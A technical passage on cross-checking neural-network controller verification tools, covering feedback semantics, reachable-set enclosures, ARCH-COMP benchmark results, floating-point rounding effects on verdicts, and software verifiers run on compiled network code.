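The difference can reverse a verdict. Let x(0) = 1, and consider the property "x never falls below 0". Under continuous feedback dx/dt = −x, so x(t) = e^(−t), which is always positive, and the property holds. Under sample-and-hold with period T, the state moves in a straight line from each reading to the next, and

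x at the next reading = (1 − T) × x at this reading.

With T = 1.5 the state goes from 1 to −0.5, and the property fails. The controller keeps pushing left after x has passed 0, because it hasn't looked again. (With T above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the system is unstable.)

Continuous feedback is not always the more favourable assumption. For example, the property "x is at most 0.55 from t = 0.5 onwards" is true with T = 0.5, because x is 0.5 at t = 0.5 and keeps falling. It is false under continuous feedback, where x(0.5) is about 0.607. The held command comes from an older and larger x, so it reduces x faster.

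Tools can also differ in when they check safety. With T = 0.9, the sampled states are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Suppose the band [0.2, 0.3] is unsafe. None of the sampled states is in it, so a tool that checks only the sampling instants returns "verified". But x(t) = 1 − t during the first period, so the system is in the band from t = 0.7 to t = 0.8. A tool that checks all times should find the violation.

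Some tools need a discrete-time plant. ARCH-COMP obtains one by forward Euler integration, which replaces dx/dt = f(x) with x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt. This is exact for the toy plant under sample-and-hold, because the velocity is constant within a period, but it is an approximation for most plants. For example, a pendulum released from rest starts to move at once, but forward Euler leaves its angle unchanged for the first step because it uses only the initial velocity.

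For several of these choices, one version of the problem is strictly harder to satisfy than the other:

| Choice | Stricter version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| When safety is checked | at all times | at sampling instants only |
| Initial set | the full set | a subset |
| Time horizon, for a safety property | longer | shorter |
| Disturbance | any variation within its bounds | constant within its bounds |
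| Choices made by people | every permitted choice | one fixed strategy |

A proof of the stricter version also proves the weaker one. So if one tool verifies a property at all times and another finds a violation at a sampling instant, the results contradict each other even though the tools solved different problems. If one tool verifies the property only at sampling instants and another finds a violation between them, both results can be correct. The table omits continuous feedback and sample-and-hold because neither is stricter than the other, as the two toy properties show.

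The type of guarantee also matters. A statistical tool reports that a property holds with some confidence, such as 90 per cent. If a sound tool then finds a violation, the statistical verdict was false, but the statistical tool may still be free of bugs because its guarantee allows for occasional errors. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of NNV with both a sound mode and a probabilistic mode based on sampling, so a tester needs to record the mode as well as the tool's name.

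### Three tests on enclosures

Besides a verdict, each closed-loop tool computes an enclosure for every time step, and an enclosure can be wrong even when it avoids the unsafe set. Let R(t) be the set of states that the system can reach at time t. A sound enclosure for time t contains all of R(t), which gives three rules for comparing tools on the same problem.

A trajectory that starts in the initial set and obeys the dynamics is in R(t) at each time t, so it must lie inside every tool's enclosure of R(t). In the toy system with T = 0.5, the run from x(0) = 1.1 reaches 0.55 at t = 0.5. A tool that reports [0.46, 0.54] for that time has a bug, whatever verdict it returns.

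Two sound enclosures for the same time must intersect, because both contain the nonempty set R(t). If one tool reports [0.45, 0.55] and another [0.56, 0.70], at least one of them is wrong, although the comparison alone isn't enough to determine which. With more than two tools, all the enclosures must have a point in common. This is stronger than requiring every pair to overlap, except when all the enclosures are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

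Sound tools can return enclosures of different sizes because they differ in precision, so a size difference alone does not show an error. Interval arithmetic gave [0.35, 0.65] for t = 0.5, three times as wide as the exact set [0.45, 0.55]. Both are sound, but the wider one is more likely to lead to "unknown". A smaller enclosure is not more trustworthy, because a bug that loses reachable states also makes enclosures smaller.

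Passing these tests is fairly weak evidence. The interval [0.46, 0.56] overlaps the exact set and contains the runs from x(0) = 1 and x(0) = 1.1, but it misses the run from 0.9. Simulating from the corners of the initial set makes sense, since extreme states often begin there. Corners aren't always enough, however, because sample-and-hold can fold the set of states. With T = 1, for instance, every initial state of the toy system lands on 0.

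One tool may report an enclosure for an instant and another for a whole interval of time. These can be compared if the instant lies in the interval, since the second enclosure contains R(t) for every t in its interval. Plots usually show only two of the state variables. Enclosures that are disjoint in such a plot are also disjoint in the full space, but enclosures that overlap in it may still be disjoint in the full space. Some tools split the initial set. JuliaReach divides it into 240 boxes for one ARCH-COMP problem, and a run that starts in one of these boxes has to stay inside the enclosures for that box. Checking the run against those enclosures is a stricter test than checking it against the union of the enclosures for all 240 boxes.

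The tests are valid only if the tools use the same semantics. For the toy system with x(0) in [0.95, 1.05], the exact reachable set at t = 0.5 is [0.475, 0.525] under sample-and-hold with T = 0.5 and about [0.576, 0.637] under continuous feedback. The two sets are disjoint, although each is correct for its own semantics.

A similar idea predates the neural network tools. In *Runtime verification for hybrid analysis tools*, Nguyen, Schilling and colleagues generated random hybrid automata (models that combine continuous motion with discrete switches), translated each one for several tools, ran the tools and parsed their outputs. The tools included Flow*, the library that CROWN-Reach now uses to handle plants. Comparing tools on plants without a network is still useful because it separates errors in the plant analysis from errors in the network analysis. ARCH-COMP has a category for nonlinear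 plants, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) lists CORA and JuliaReach among that year's six tools.

### Why a simulation needs an error bound

The test with trajectories assumes that the trajectory is correct, but an ordinary simulator only approximates it. For the toy system under continuous feedback, forward Euler with a single step of 0.5 gives x(0.5) = 0.5, whereas the true value is about 0.6065. A sound and very precise tool might report [0.606, 0.607]. The simulated point lies outside this enclosure, so a tester who trusted the simulator would wrongly conclude that the tool is unsound.

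Smaller steps help. Ten steps of 0.05 give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, and better integration methods are far more accurate than Euler's. But some error always remains, so the test needs a bound on it. For Euler's method with step h, a standard bound on the error at time t is

(hM / 2L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

where L limits how strongly the velocity depends on the state, and M limits the size of the second derivative of x. In this example both are 1, and with h = 0.05 the bound at t = 0.5 is about 0.016. The true state therefore lies between 0.582 and 0.615. The tool fails the test only if its enclosure misses this entire interval. Rounding in the simulator adds an error of its own, which is usually much smaller.

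A simulation with an error bound is an enclosure for a single initial state, so the trajectory test becomes a special case of testing whether two enclosures intersect. CORA and JuliaReach can both produce such validated simulations. It is better to take the simulation from a tool other than the one under test, since a bug in a shared library could affect both results in the same way. For the same reason, CORA is a poor check on NNV's treatment of nonlinear plants.

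Controllers that choose between separate commands cause another problem. If two advisories have almost equal scores, a tiny error in the simulated state can change which one is chosen, and the simulated aircraft may then climb when the real one would descend. A validated simulation has to follow both possibilities until it can rule one out. CROWN-Reach handles the corresponding problem for sets by checking at each step that only one advisory is possible.

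### The ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers

The ARCH-COMP category compares tools on closed loops with neural network controllers. The organisers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists five participants for 2024: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and the statistical tool GoTube. In 2025 immrax joined and GoTube was absent. NNV was absent in 2026, which left four tools.

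The 12 benchmarks have stayed the same since 2024. Some have several controllers or settings, which makes 23 instances in CORA's results for 2026. For each instance, a tool's table shows the running time and a tick for verified, a cross for violated or a question mark for unknown.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Control period | Verdicts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | keep a safe distance from a braking car | 0.1 s | 4 verified |
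| TORA, a cart on a spring | stay in a box or reach a target | 1 s or 0.5 s | all verified |
| Unicycle, a simple car | reach a target | 0.2 s | 3 verified |
| VerticalCAS | keep aircraft apart in altitude | 1 s | depend on the climb rate and the pilot |
| Single pendulum | bring the angle within limits in time | 0.05 s | 3 verified, 1 violated |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | stay within limits | 0.05 s | 2 verified, 1 unknown |
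| Double pendulum, more robust controller | stay within limits | 0.02 s | 3 violated |
| Airplane | limit sideways drift and rotation | 0.1 s | 3 violated |
| Attitude control | keep a rotating body out of an unsafe set | 0.1 s | 3 verified, 1 violated |
| Quadrotor | reach and hold an altitude | 0.1 s | 2 verified, 1 unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | obey a speed limit that depends on distance | 1 s | 2 unknown |
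| Navigation | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 0.2 s | all verified, but only 2 tools list the standard controller |
| CartPole | balance a pole almost perfectly | 0.02 s | 1 verified on a smaller initial set, 1 unknown |

Tools rarely return opposite verdicts on the same instance. This happened twice in 2026, on the single pendulum and attitude control benchmarks. Both cases involved immrax, which supports only continuous feedback, while the benchmarks specify sample-and-hold.

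On the double pendulum with the more robust controller, three tools reported a violation. CROWN-Reach found one by simulating from the point where all four state variables are 1.3. JuliaReach started from the same corner of the initial set and computed a validated enclosure that leaves the safe region within eighteen control periods. CORA also reported a verified violating run. This agreement is quite convincing because the tools use different methods and a tester can replay the violating runs.

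Other ticks overstate what the tool verified. CORA verified CartPole only after reducing each side of the initial set to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original volume. JuliaReach's 2024 table has a tick labelled "small X0" for the quadrotor, on an initial set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, a trillionth of the original volume. Later tables have a question mark for the full set. GoTube's 2024 table has a tick labelled "trajectories only" for spacecraft docking on the full initial set, although the tool could not verify the safety property for that set.

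GoTube's other ticks each have a confidence of 90 per cent. It had 16 of them in 2024, so one or two false ones would be consistent with its guarantee. For many benchmarks it also computed the reachable set only at given time steps, and the plots join the simulated states with straight lines. A line that crosses an unsafe region therefore does not show that the system enters it. The system may also cross the region between steps even if all the computed sets avoid it, as in the example with the band.

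Tools also differ in how they model disturbances and human choices. JuliaReach treats the small unknown error in the unicycle's acceleration as constant during a run, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies over time. The error is at most 0.0001, but the margin is also small because the car reaches its target only at the last moment. In VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. The specification requires safety for all of them, but tools may use one fixed strategy, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify the first strategy and find a violation under the second. The violation refutes the original specification, but a proof for either strategy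 alone would not establish it. Even the second strategy may miss the worst case, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now may lead to a more helpful advisory later.

The written specifications contain mistakes that can make tools appear to disagree. For VerticalCAS, the 2026 report gives target climb rates of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute. The text says that the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation decreases each second, but the equation adds one to it. The tools agree on this benchmark anyway, perhaps because their developers worked from existing code. For the sigmoid controller of TORA, the 2024 report gives the command as 11f(x), where f(x) is the network's output. According to a note on CROWN-Reach's results, the competition used 22(f(x) − 0.5) instead. An output of 0.5 gives a command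 of 5.5 by the first formula and 0 by the second. The 2026 report still has the first formula.

### The single pendulum in 2026

The single pendulum is the clearest case of opposite verdicts. A ball sits at the end of a massless beam, and a motor applies a torque T at the pivot. With the benchmark's parameters, the angle θ from the upright position obeys

d²θ/dt² = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2, so in most starting states the pendulum is already falling away from upright. The controller updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radians from 0.5 seconds to 1 second, so the controller has ten periods to stop the fall and bring the angle back within that range.

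| Tool | Feedback | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | sample-and-hold | verified | 4.083 s |
| CROWN-Reach | sample-and-hold | verified | 0.647 s |
| JuliaReach | sample-and-hold | verified | 4.137 s |
| immrax | continuous | violated | 0.028 s |

JuliaReach split the initial set into 12 boxes to get this result. NNV and GoTube also verified the benchmark in earlier years, NNV after splitting the set into 1,400 regions. The evidence from immrax is a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set (angle 1.175, velocity 0.2) that is still outside the safe range at 0.5 seconds. Under continuous feedback, one such run is enough to show a violation, provided that the simulation error is smaller than the distance by which the run misses the safe range. It would then outweigh the results of the other tools, which suggest that immrax has a bug.

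Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback model, as did *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) when immrax first took part. That explanation is plausible because the toy system behaves the same way on "x is at most 0.55 from t = 0.5 onwards", where sample-and-hold meets the deadline because it holds a stronger command for longer. The pendulum's controller may benefit from the same effect, in which case the disagreement is only apparent.

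Neither report describes an experiment that would confirm this, but a tester could easily simulate the pendulum from the upper corner, with error bounds, under both sample-and-hold and continuous feedback. If the explanation is right, the pendulum will be inside the limit at 0.5 seconds with sample-and-hold and outside it with continuous feedback. The tester could also shorten the control period in one of the other tools, since sample-and-hold approaches continuous feedback as the period shrinks. In the toy system, x(0.5) is 0.5 with one period, 0.5625 with two and 0.599 with ten, approaching 0.607. On the pendulum, a tool that verifies the benchmark at 0.05 seconds should stop verifying it at some shorter period. If it still returned "verified" at extremely short periods, the disagreement with immrax would be genuine.

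The opposite verdicts on attitude control are more puzzling. The results table for immrax has a cross in both 2025 and 2026, and the discussion in both reports treats the benchmark as a second example of the effect of continuous feedback. However, each report's paragraph on immrax says that the tool verified the benchmark. The wording of the specification may explain this contradiction. In the 2026 report, it describes an unsafe set that the system should not reach, then adds, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Someone who followed that sentence could mark a successful safety proof with a cross, in which case the tools would not disagree. Before looking for a bug in any of them, a tester should check whether immrax's enclosures reach the unsafe set.

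### What the repeatability evaluation checks

ARCH-COMP also checks that other people can reproduce the tools' results. Johnson (2023) writes in *ARCH-COMP23 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that the aim is to make the results more reproducible and increase confidence in them. Participants submit each tool with scripts to run it and a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building a container with all the software the tool needs. The evaluation system runs every container on the same hardware and displays the log and the results. The process diagram in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) shows that the user checks these results before publishing them, and that the system then stores them in a public archive.

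This shows that the submitted program runs outside its developers' laboratory and reproduces their submitted results. It also makes running times easier to compare, although participants tune their tools for each benchmark. The archive is valuable for differential testing because it provides working copies of several tools and their earlier versions. A tester can rerun them, extract the enclosures and apply the tests above. It is also useful to compare versions of one tool. For example, JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries before the 2026 competition and cut the time for one double pendulum instance from 40 minutes to 14 without changing the verdict.

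Repeatability doesn't show that a verdict is correct. A program with a wrong sign in its plant equations gives the same wrong answer on every machine. Running the container also doesn't show that the tool solved the benchmark as written. For example, immrax's results are repeatable, but they are for continuous feedback. The evaluation also didn't resolve the contradiction over attitude control that appeared in the reports two years in a row.

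## Rounding, tolerances and the deployed controller

Two verifiers can read the same files, model the plant in the same way and still answer different questions because they treat arithmetic differently. A verdict can be about any of the following:

- the *real network*, the function that the weights define in exact real arithmetic
- the *reference program*, one fixed piece of software that computes this function approximately, such as a particular version of ONNX Runtime on a particular processor
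- the *deployed program*, the code that runs on the aircraft or vehicle, with its own compiler, libraries and hardware

Most verifiers reason about the real network, and testers replay counterexamples on a reference program. But only the deployed program can cause an accident.

### Where the three differ

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers. This format has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, as Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, explain, which gives about seven decimal digits. After every operation, the processor rounds the result to a number that the format can hold. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) the format holds only even numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

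(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, the processor rounds 16,777,217 back down to 16,777,216, and then does the same again.

This matters for networks because each neuron adds up many products. A single run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications and as many additions. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the ONNX format does not necessarily fix the order of these operations. Each library can therefore choose an order that runs fast. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for graphics processors (GPUs), and found that their outputs already differed after the first layer. They also changed one pixel of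 an image by up to a millionth and saw the output jump irregularly. No ReLU had switched between active and inactive, so the output would have changed linearly in exact arithmetic, and the jumps came from rounding.

On [0, 2], 32-bit arithmetic happens to compute the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) without error. If x can be as large as 20,000,000, however, rounding can change the output. At x = 16,777,218, the network outputs 1 in exact arithmetic, but a 32-bit program rounds x − 1 to 16,777,216 and outputs 2. A 64-bit program has enough digits to output 1. The property "the command never exceeds 1" therefore holds for the exact network and a 64-bit reference program, but not for a 32-bit deployed program.

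Normalised inputs are never that large, and the resulting errors are usually tiny, but they still matter when a property leaves no room for error. For example, the SoftSign activation function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, Manino and colleagues found that it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that a network computed in real arithmetic never lowers its command when its input rises, and the program could still lower it.

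### How a tolerance changes the question

Anyone who replays a counterexample has to decide what to do about rounding. The usual solution is to allow a small tolerance, but this changes the query. Consider

0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 1.00005.

The largest output is 1, so the correct verdict is unsat. Suppose one tool proves this, but another returns sat with x = 1.5, where the output is 1. If the checker allows outputs to miss the threshold by up to 0.0001, it is testing f(x) ≥ 0.99995, and x = 1.5 passes. The checker could then accept both verdicts, even though sat is correct only for the relaxed query.

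A tolerance on the inputs enlarges the region instead. Consider

0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 and f(x) ≥ 0.90005.

Here f(x) = x, so the largest output is 0.9 and the query is unsat. The point x = 0.90005 satisfies the output condition exactly but lies outside the box, so it passes only if the checker relaxes the box.

Relaxing the box can have a much larger effect than relaxing the output. The slope of f is at most 1, so moving the input by 0.0001 moves the output by no more than 0.0001, but in a network with a slope of 1,000 the same change moves the output by 0.1. On the ACAS Xu networks, a tolerance of 0.0001 in the normalised distance is about 6 feet. Property 3 covers a range of only 300 feet, so relaxing both ends by that much would widen it by 4 per cent.

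### The 2026 competition rule

Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed a fixed tolerance on the constraints. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, so the organisers changed the procedure for 2026. The checker now works as follows:

1. It takes the input from the tool's counterexample and ignores any output values that the tool reported.
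2. It compares this input with the original input constraints, without any tolerance.
3. It runs the network on the input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's developers chose.
4. It compares the resulting outputs with the original output constraints.

If the input and the outputs both satisfy their constraints exactly, the counterexample is CORRECT. If the input satisfies its constraints exactly but the outputs do so only within 0.0001, it is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. Both classes escape a penalty, but only a CORRECT counterexample can refute another tool's unsat verdict. (The report is inconsistent about points. It says that only CORRECT counterexamples earn the regular score, and then that the tolerance class earns full points too.)

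The toy queries come out like this:

| Query | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 0.8 | x = 0.9 | CORRECT |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) ≥ 1.00005 | x = 1.5 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 and f(x) ≥ 0.90005 | x = 0.9 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 and f(x) ≥ 0.90005 | x = 0.90005 | rejected |

In the second and third rows, a tool that returned unsat keeps its credit. This is a sensible compromise, since the burden of proof in the competition is on the tool that claims a violation, and a counterexample that needs the tolerance does not prove one. Outside the competition, if the only counterexample in a disagreement needs the tolerance, the tester should suspect rounding before looking for a bug in the tool that returned unsat.

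The strict input check can reject a valid counterexample because of rounding. Verifiers often return a corner of the input box as their counterexample. If the upper limit is 0.1, a tool that rounds the corner to 32 bits may put it about a billionth outside the box, because the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. Jia and Rinard avoided this problem in their experiments by moving each limit inwards until it satisfied the constraint in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

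The organisers acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also computes with finite precision, so its output isn't necessarily that of the real network. A counterexample extremely close to the boundary can change class depending on how the program executes the network. Fixing the software versions makes the result reproducible but, they admit, not independent of the implementation. The processor can also vary because tools run on different machine types, so the same borderline input could in principle be CORRECT for one tool and CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE for another.

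A CORRECT counterexample can also refute a verdict that is mathematically true. Take the toy network with 32-bit weights and the query

0 ≤ x ≤ 20,000,000 and f(x) ≥ 1.5.

In real arithmetic this query is unsat. But if ONNX Runtime computes f in 32-bit arithmetic, it outputs 2 at x = 16,777,218, and the counterexample is CORRECT without any tolerance. The tool that returned unsat would then count as wrong, although it solved the problem most verifiers are designed to solve. The two tools don't really disagree, because they solved different problems. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the right answer is unsat if the query declares its variables as `real` and sat if it declares them as `float32`.

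### Wrong verdicts caused by rounding

Several tools can return invalid counterexamples on the same benchmark. In *NeuroCodeBench*, slides for a 2023 workshop, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) describe trying to reproduce a result from the 2022 competition. The benchmark concerned a ground robot, and the network had three hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Five tools had returned a counterexample: α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum, VeriNet and Peregrinn. When the researchers recomputed the outputs, none of the five counterexamples violated the assertion.

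According to a footnote, they had converted the network to plain C with onnx2c and compiled it with MinGW-w64. The slides don't show whether the counterexamples worked on the competition's reference program but failed on this one, or whether they needed the competition's tolerance. In either case, five tools reported a violation that did not occur in the code.

This seems to be rare. For a later version of the same benchmark collection, Manino and colleagues replayed the competition's counterexamples for 208 unsafe queries on C code and had to drop only two. All five counterexamples for one of these queries failed, as did all six for the other. It makes sense that the failures are concentrated in a few queries, because if a property is only barely false, every tool's counterexample has to lie close to the boundary.

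Rounding can also cause false unsat verdicts, which are more worrying. Jia and Rinard showed this for image classifiers using MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small perturbation would change its class. Then they searched the permitted perturbations for one that made the PyTorch program misclassify the image. They found such perturbations for several PyTorch implementations, but had to search separately for each because the rounding errors differ.

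They also proved that, for any continuous classifier that is robust at some input of a class and does not assign every input to that class, there are inputs where this could happen. For any positive number E, some input has a worst-case margin (the smallest lead of the correct class over the others, among all permitted perturbations) between 0 and E. This is because the worst-case margin varies continuously and is positive at one input and negative at another, so it takes every value in between. When E is smaller than the rounding error, a proof about the network in real arithmetic no longer determines what the program does at that input.

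*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), an independent study, reports violations for unaltered test images, inside the region that a verifier had certified. This largely answers the objection that these inputs are artificial because Jia and Rinard had to alter the brightness of the original image.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, looked at the network instead of the input. They point out that a complete verifier's guarantee holds only if the network runs in arbitrary-precision arithmetic and the verifier is reliable, and that neither is true in practice. In their networks, rounding makes the robustness computed by the verifier differ from the actual robustness. Jia and Rinard also misled CROWN, an incomplete verifier that α,β-CROWN builds on, when they could choose the architecture and weights.

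These experiments involve an adversary, but engineers who train a controller don't usually try to deceive their own verifier. They are more likely to encounter a property that, by accident, holds by only a tiny margin. An adversary becomes relevant when an organisation uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

A verifier can protect its own calculations with directed rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the sum (16,777,216 + 1) + 1, the first addition gives the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218] and the second gives [16,777,216, 16,777,220], which contains the exact answer, 16,777,218.

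PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs, where the tool uses directed rounding. The GPU version relies on PyTorch, and Tsao and Talbot explain that PyTorch does not let a program control the direction of rounding.

Tsao and Talbot compared PyRAT with three other verifiers and their own solver, JET, which uses directed rounding on both CPUs and GPUs. They chose nine instances of SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers, and gave each tool five minutes per instance. They switched off the tools' counterexample searches to test only the proof methods. PyRAT's GPU version returned unsat for two small instances whose correct answer was sat. α,β-CROWN made the same error on both instances when run on a CPU and on one of them when run on a GPU. NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET gave no wrong answers, but NeuralSAT crashed on one instance, and Marabou and JET often ran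 out of time.

PyRAT's CPU version also made no mistakes, but it decided only one of the nine instances. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time spent repeatedly switching the processor's rounding mode. The sound version is therefore a poor everyday tool, though it may still be useful for rechecking a small query on which faster tools disagree.

Nine instances are too few to rank the tools, and the results depend on the unusual settings. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved the whole SAT-ReLU benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition, where they ran with their own settings and with attacks switched on. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to rounding, but they don't trace any of them to a particular operation, so an ordinary coding mistake could also be the cause. The comparison shows that a tester should run each tool in more than one configuration, because a quick attack can find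 the counterexample first and hide the error in a proof method that would have wrongly returned unsat.

Directed rounding makes a verifier's result more reliable for the network in real arithmetic, but that result may not hold for the deployed program. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain every output of the network in real arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. The toy network shows that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. For x between 1 and 20,000,000, a symbolic verifier simplifies x − (x − 1) to 1 and correctly proves that the output in real arithmetic never exceeds 1, but the 32-bit program outputs 2 at x = 16,777,218.

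Plain interval arithmetic covers the deployed program if the verifier uses the same number format and performs the same operations in the same order. Rounding to the nearest number never goes below rounding down or above rounding up, so the program's result stays inside the interval at every step. If the order differs, the program's result can fall outside the interval. For example, when computing 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 in single precision, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 first gets exactly 16,777,218, which is a sound bound on the real sum, but a program that adds from left to right returns 16,777,216.

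So the verifier needs to model the order of the operations, which on a GPU can change from run to run. This gap also occurs outside toy examples with extreme numbers. Researchers have demonstrated networks for which every theoretically sound verifier they knew of gives misleading results, because the networks behave differently in one deployment environment than in exact arithmetic. Running several of these verifiers would not help, because all of them could correctly describe the network in exact arithmetic without describing the program that runs.

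Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by using quantised networks, whose weights and activations are small integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the numbers don't overflow, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. But quantising a network changes the function it computes, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites evidence that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones. The engineer therefore has to verify the quantised network itself, with a tool that supports it.

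### Verifying the C code

Another option is to verify the deployed program directly. Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC take C code and an assertion and try to prove that the assertion never fails. They model the program's 32-bit operations in the order the program executes them, so in principle they can determine whether the deployed controller itself satisfies the property.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, by Manino and colleagues, tests software verifiers on 912 C programs, of which 450 are safe and 462 unsafe. The programs include single mathematical functions, activation functions, individual layers and complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Unlike in the annual competition, the right answers are known in advance. For functions with one 32-bit input, Manino and colleagues tried every possible value. They constructed other programs so that the answer follows from the design, for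 example by encoding a logical formula as a ReLU network.

The answers are less certain for the programs converted from the 2022 competition. Replaying counterexamples on the C code could confirm the unsafe ones, but the 125 safe ones depend on verifiers that reason about the network in real arithmetic. Those verifiers can miss the differences between the network and its C code that the benchmark is about.

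They ran eight software verifiers in their 2024 versions, with 15 minutes of CPU time for each program.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly safe | Wrongly unsafe | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
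| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22 per cent) were wrong. These were only about 3 per cent of all runs, because 86 per cent of runs ended without a verdict. All but ten of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify an unsafe program. The ten false proofs all came from PeSCo, on networks that encode logical formulas.

Many of the false alarms stem from the C mathematics library and have little to do with neural networks. Most of these tools have no model of how the library computes functions such as the exponential, so they may allow results that the real function never returns. When the researchers supplied the source code of one such library, MUSL, the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs almost disappeared. With the same code, CPAChecker and PeSCo returned more verdicts than before, but most of them were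 wrong. The library doesn't explain every error, because CBMC also gave 24 wrong verdicts on formula networks that use only ReLU.

The main difficulty for controllers is size. The collection includes 296 programs with networks that learned to balance a pole on a cart, fly an aircraft into formation or dock a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven tools solved none. These networks have at most 512 neurons. No tool returned a verdict on the robot benchmark or two similar ones.

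The researchers all help develop ESBMC, which does well in the table, but they used the public version without adjusting it for the benchmark. They also report that its 2023 version returned 295 wrong verdicts on these programs, largely because of a mistake in an unrelated proof method that nobody had noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version returned no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved more programs, 231, but returned ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version returned none but solved only 114. A tester who uses ESBMC to settle a disagreement should therefore record its version and not assume that the latest is the most capable.

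### Leaving a margin

Since software verifiers can't yet handle most controllers, the practical alternative is to prove a slightly stronger property of the real network. Suppose each output of the deployed program differs from the real output by at most δ. Then the program's command stays below 1.5 if the real command stays below 1.5 − δ, so the tester checks that the query f(x) ≥ 1.5 − δ is unsat. The same relaxation caused trouble in the competition, but here every tool receives the relaxed query, and the relaxation makes a safe verdict harder to obtain.

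When the controller compares two scores, each can be off by up to δ, so the margin has to be 2δ. In property 3 of ACAS Xu, each line Y_0 ≤ Y_i becomes Y_0 ≤ Y_i + 2δ. If the new query is unsat, the deployed program never gives clear of conflict the lowest score in that region. A sat verdict also holds for the deployed program if the counterexample satisfies Y_0 ≤ Y_i − 2δ for every i. Between these two cases, the verdict depends on the hardware, and tools that disagree may both be working correctly.

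The value of δ has to come from somewhere. For a neuron that adds n products, a standard bound on the rounding error is

nu/(1 − nu) × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit numbers. It holds for every order of addition, provided that no number overflows or becomes too small for the format. With 50 products of size 1, the bound is about 0.00015, slightly more than the competition's tolerance. A ReLU never enlarges an error, but the next layer multiplies the error by its weights and adds its own rounding, so the bound can grow quickly in a deep network. Real errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel.

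The bound assumes that the program computes these products. Winograd convolution, one of the methods that Jia and Rinard tested, rearranges the calculation and needs a separate analysis. The number format matters even more. Some accelerators use BFloat16, a 16-bit format with u = 2⁻⁸. If the additions also use that format, the factor in front of the sum for 50 products rises from about three millionths to about a quarter. Few useful properties would still hold with a margin that large.

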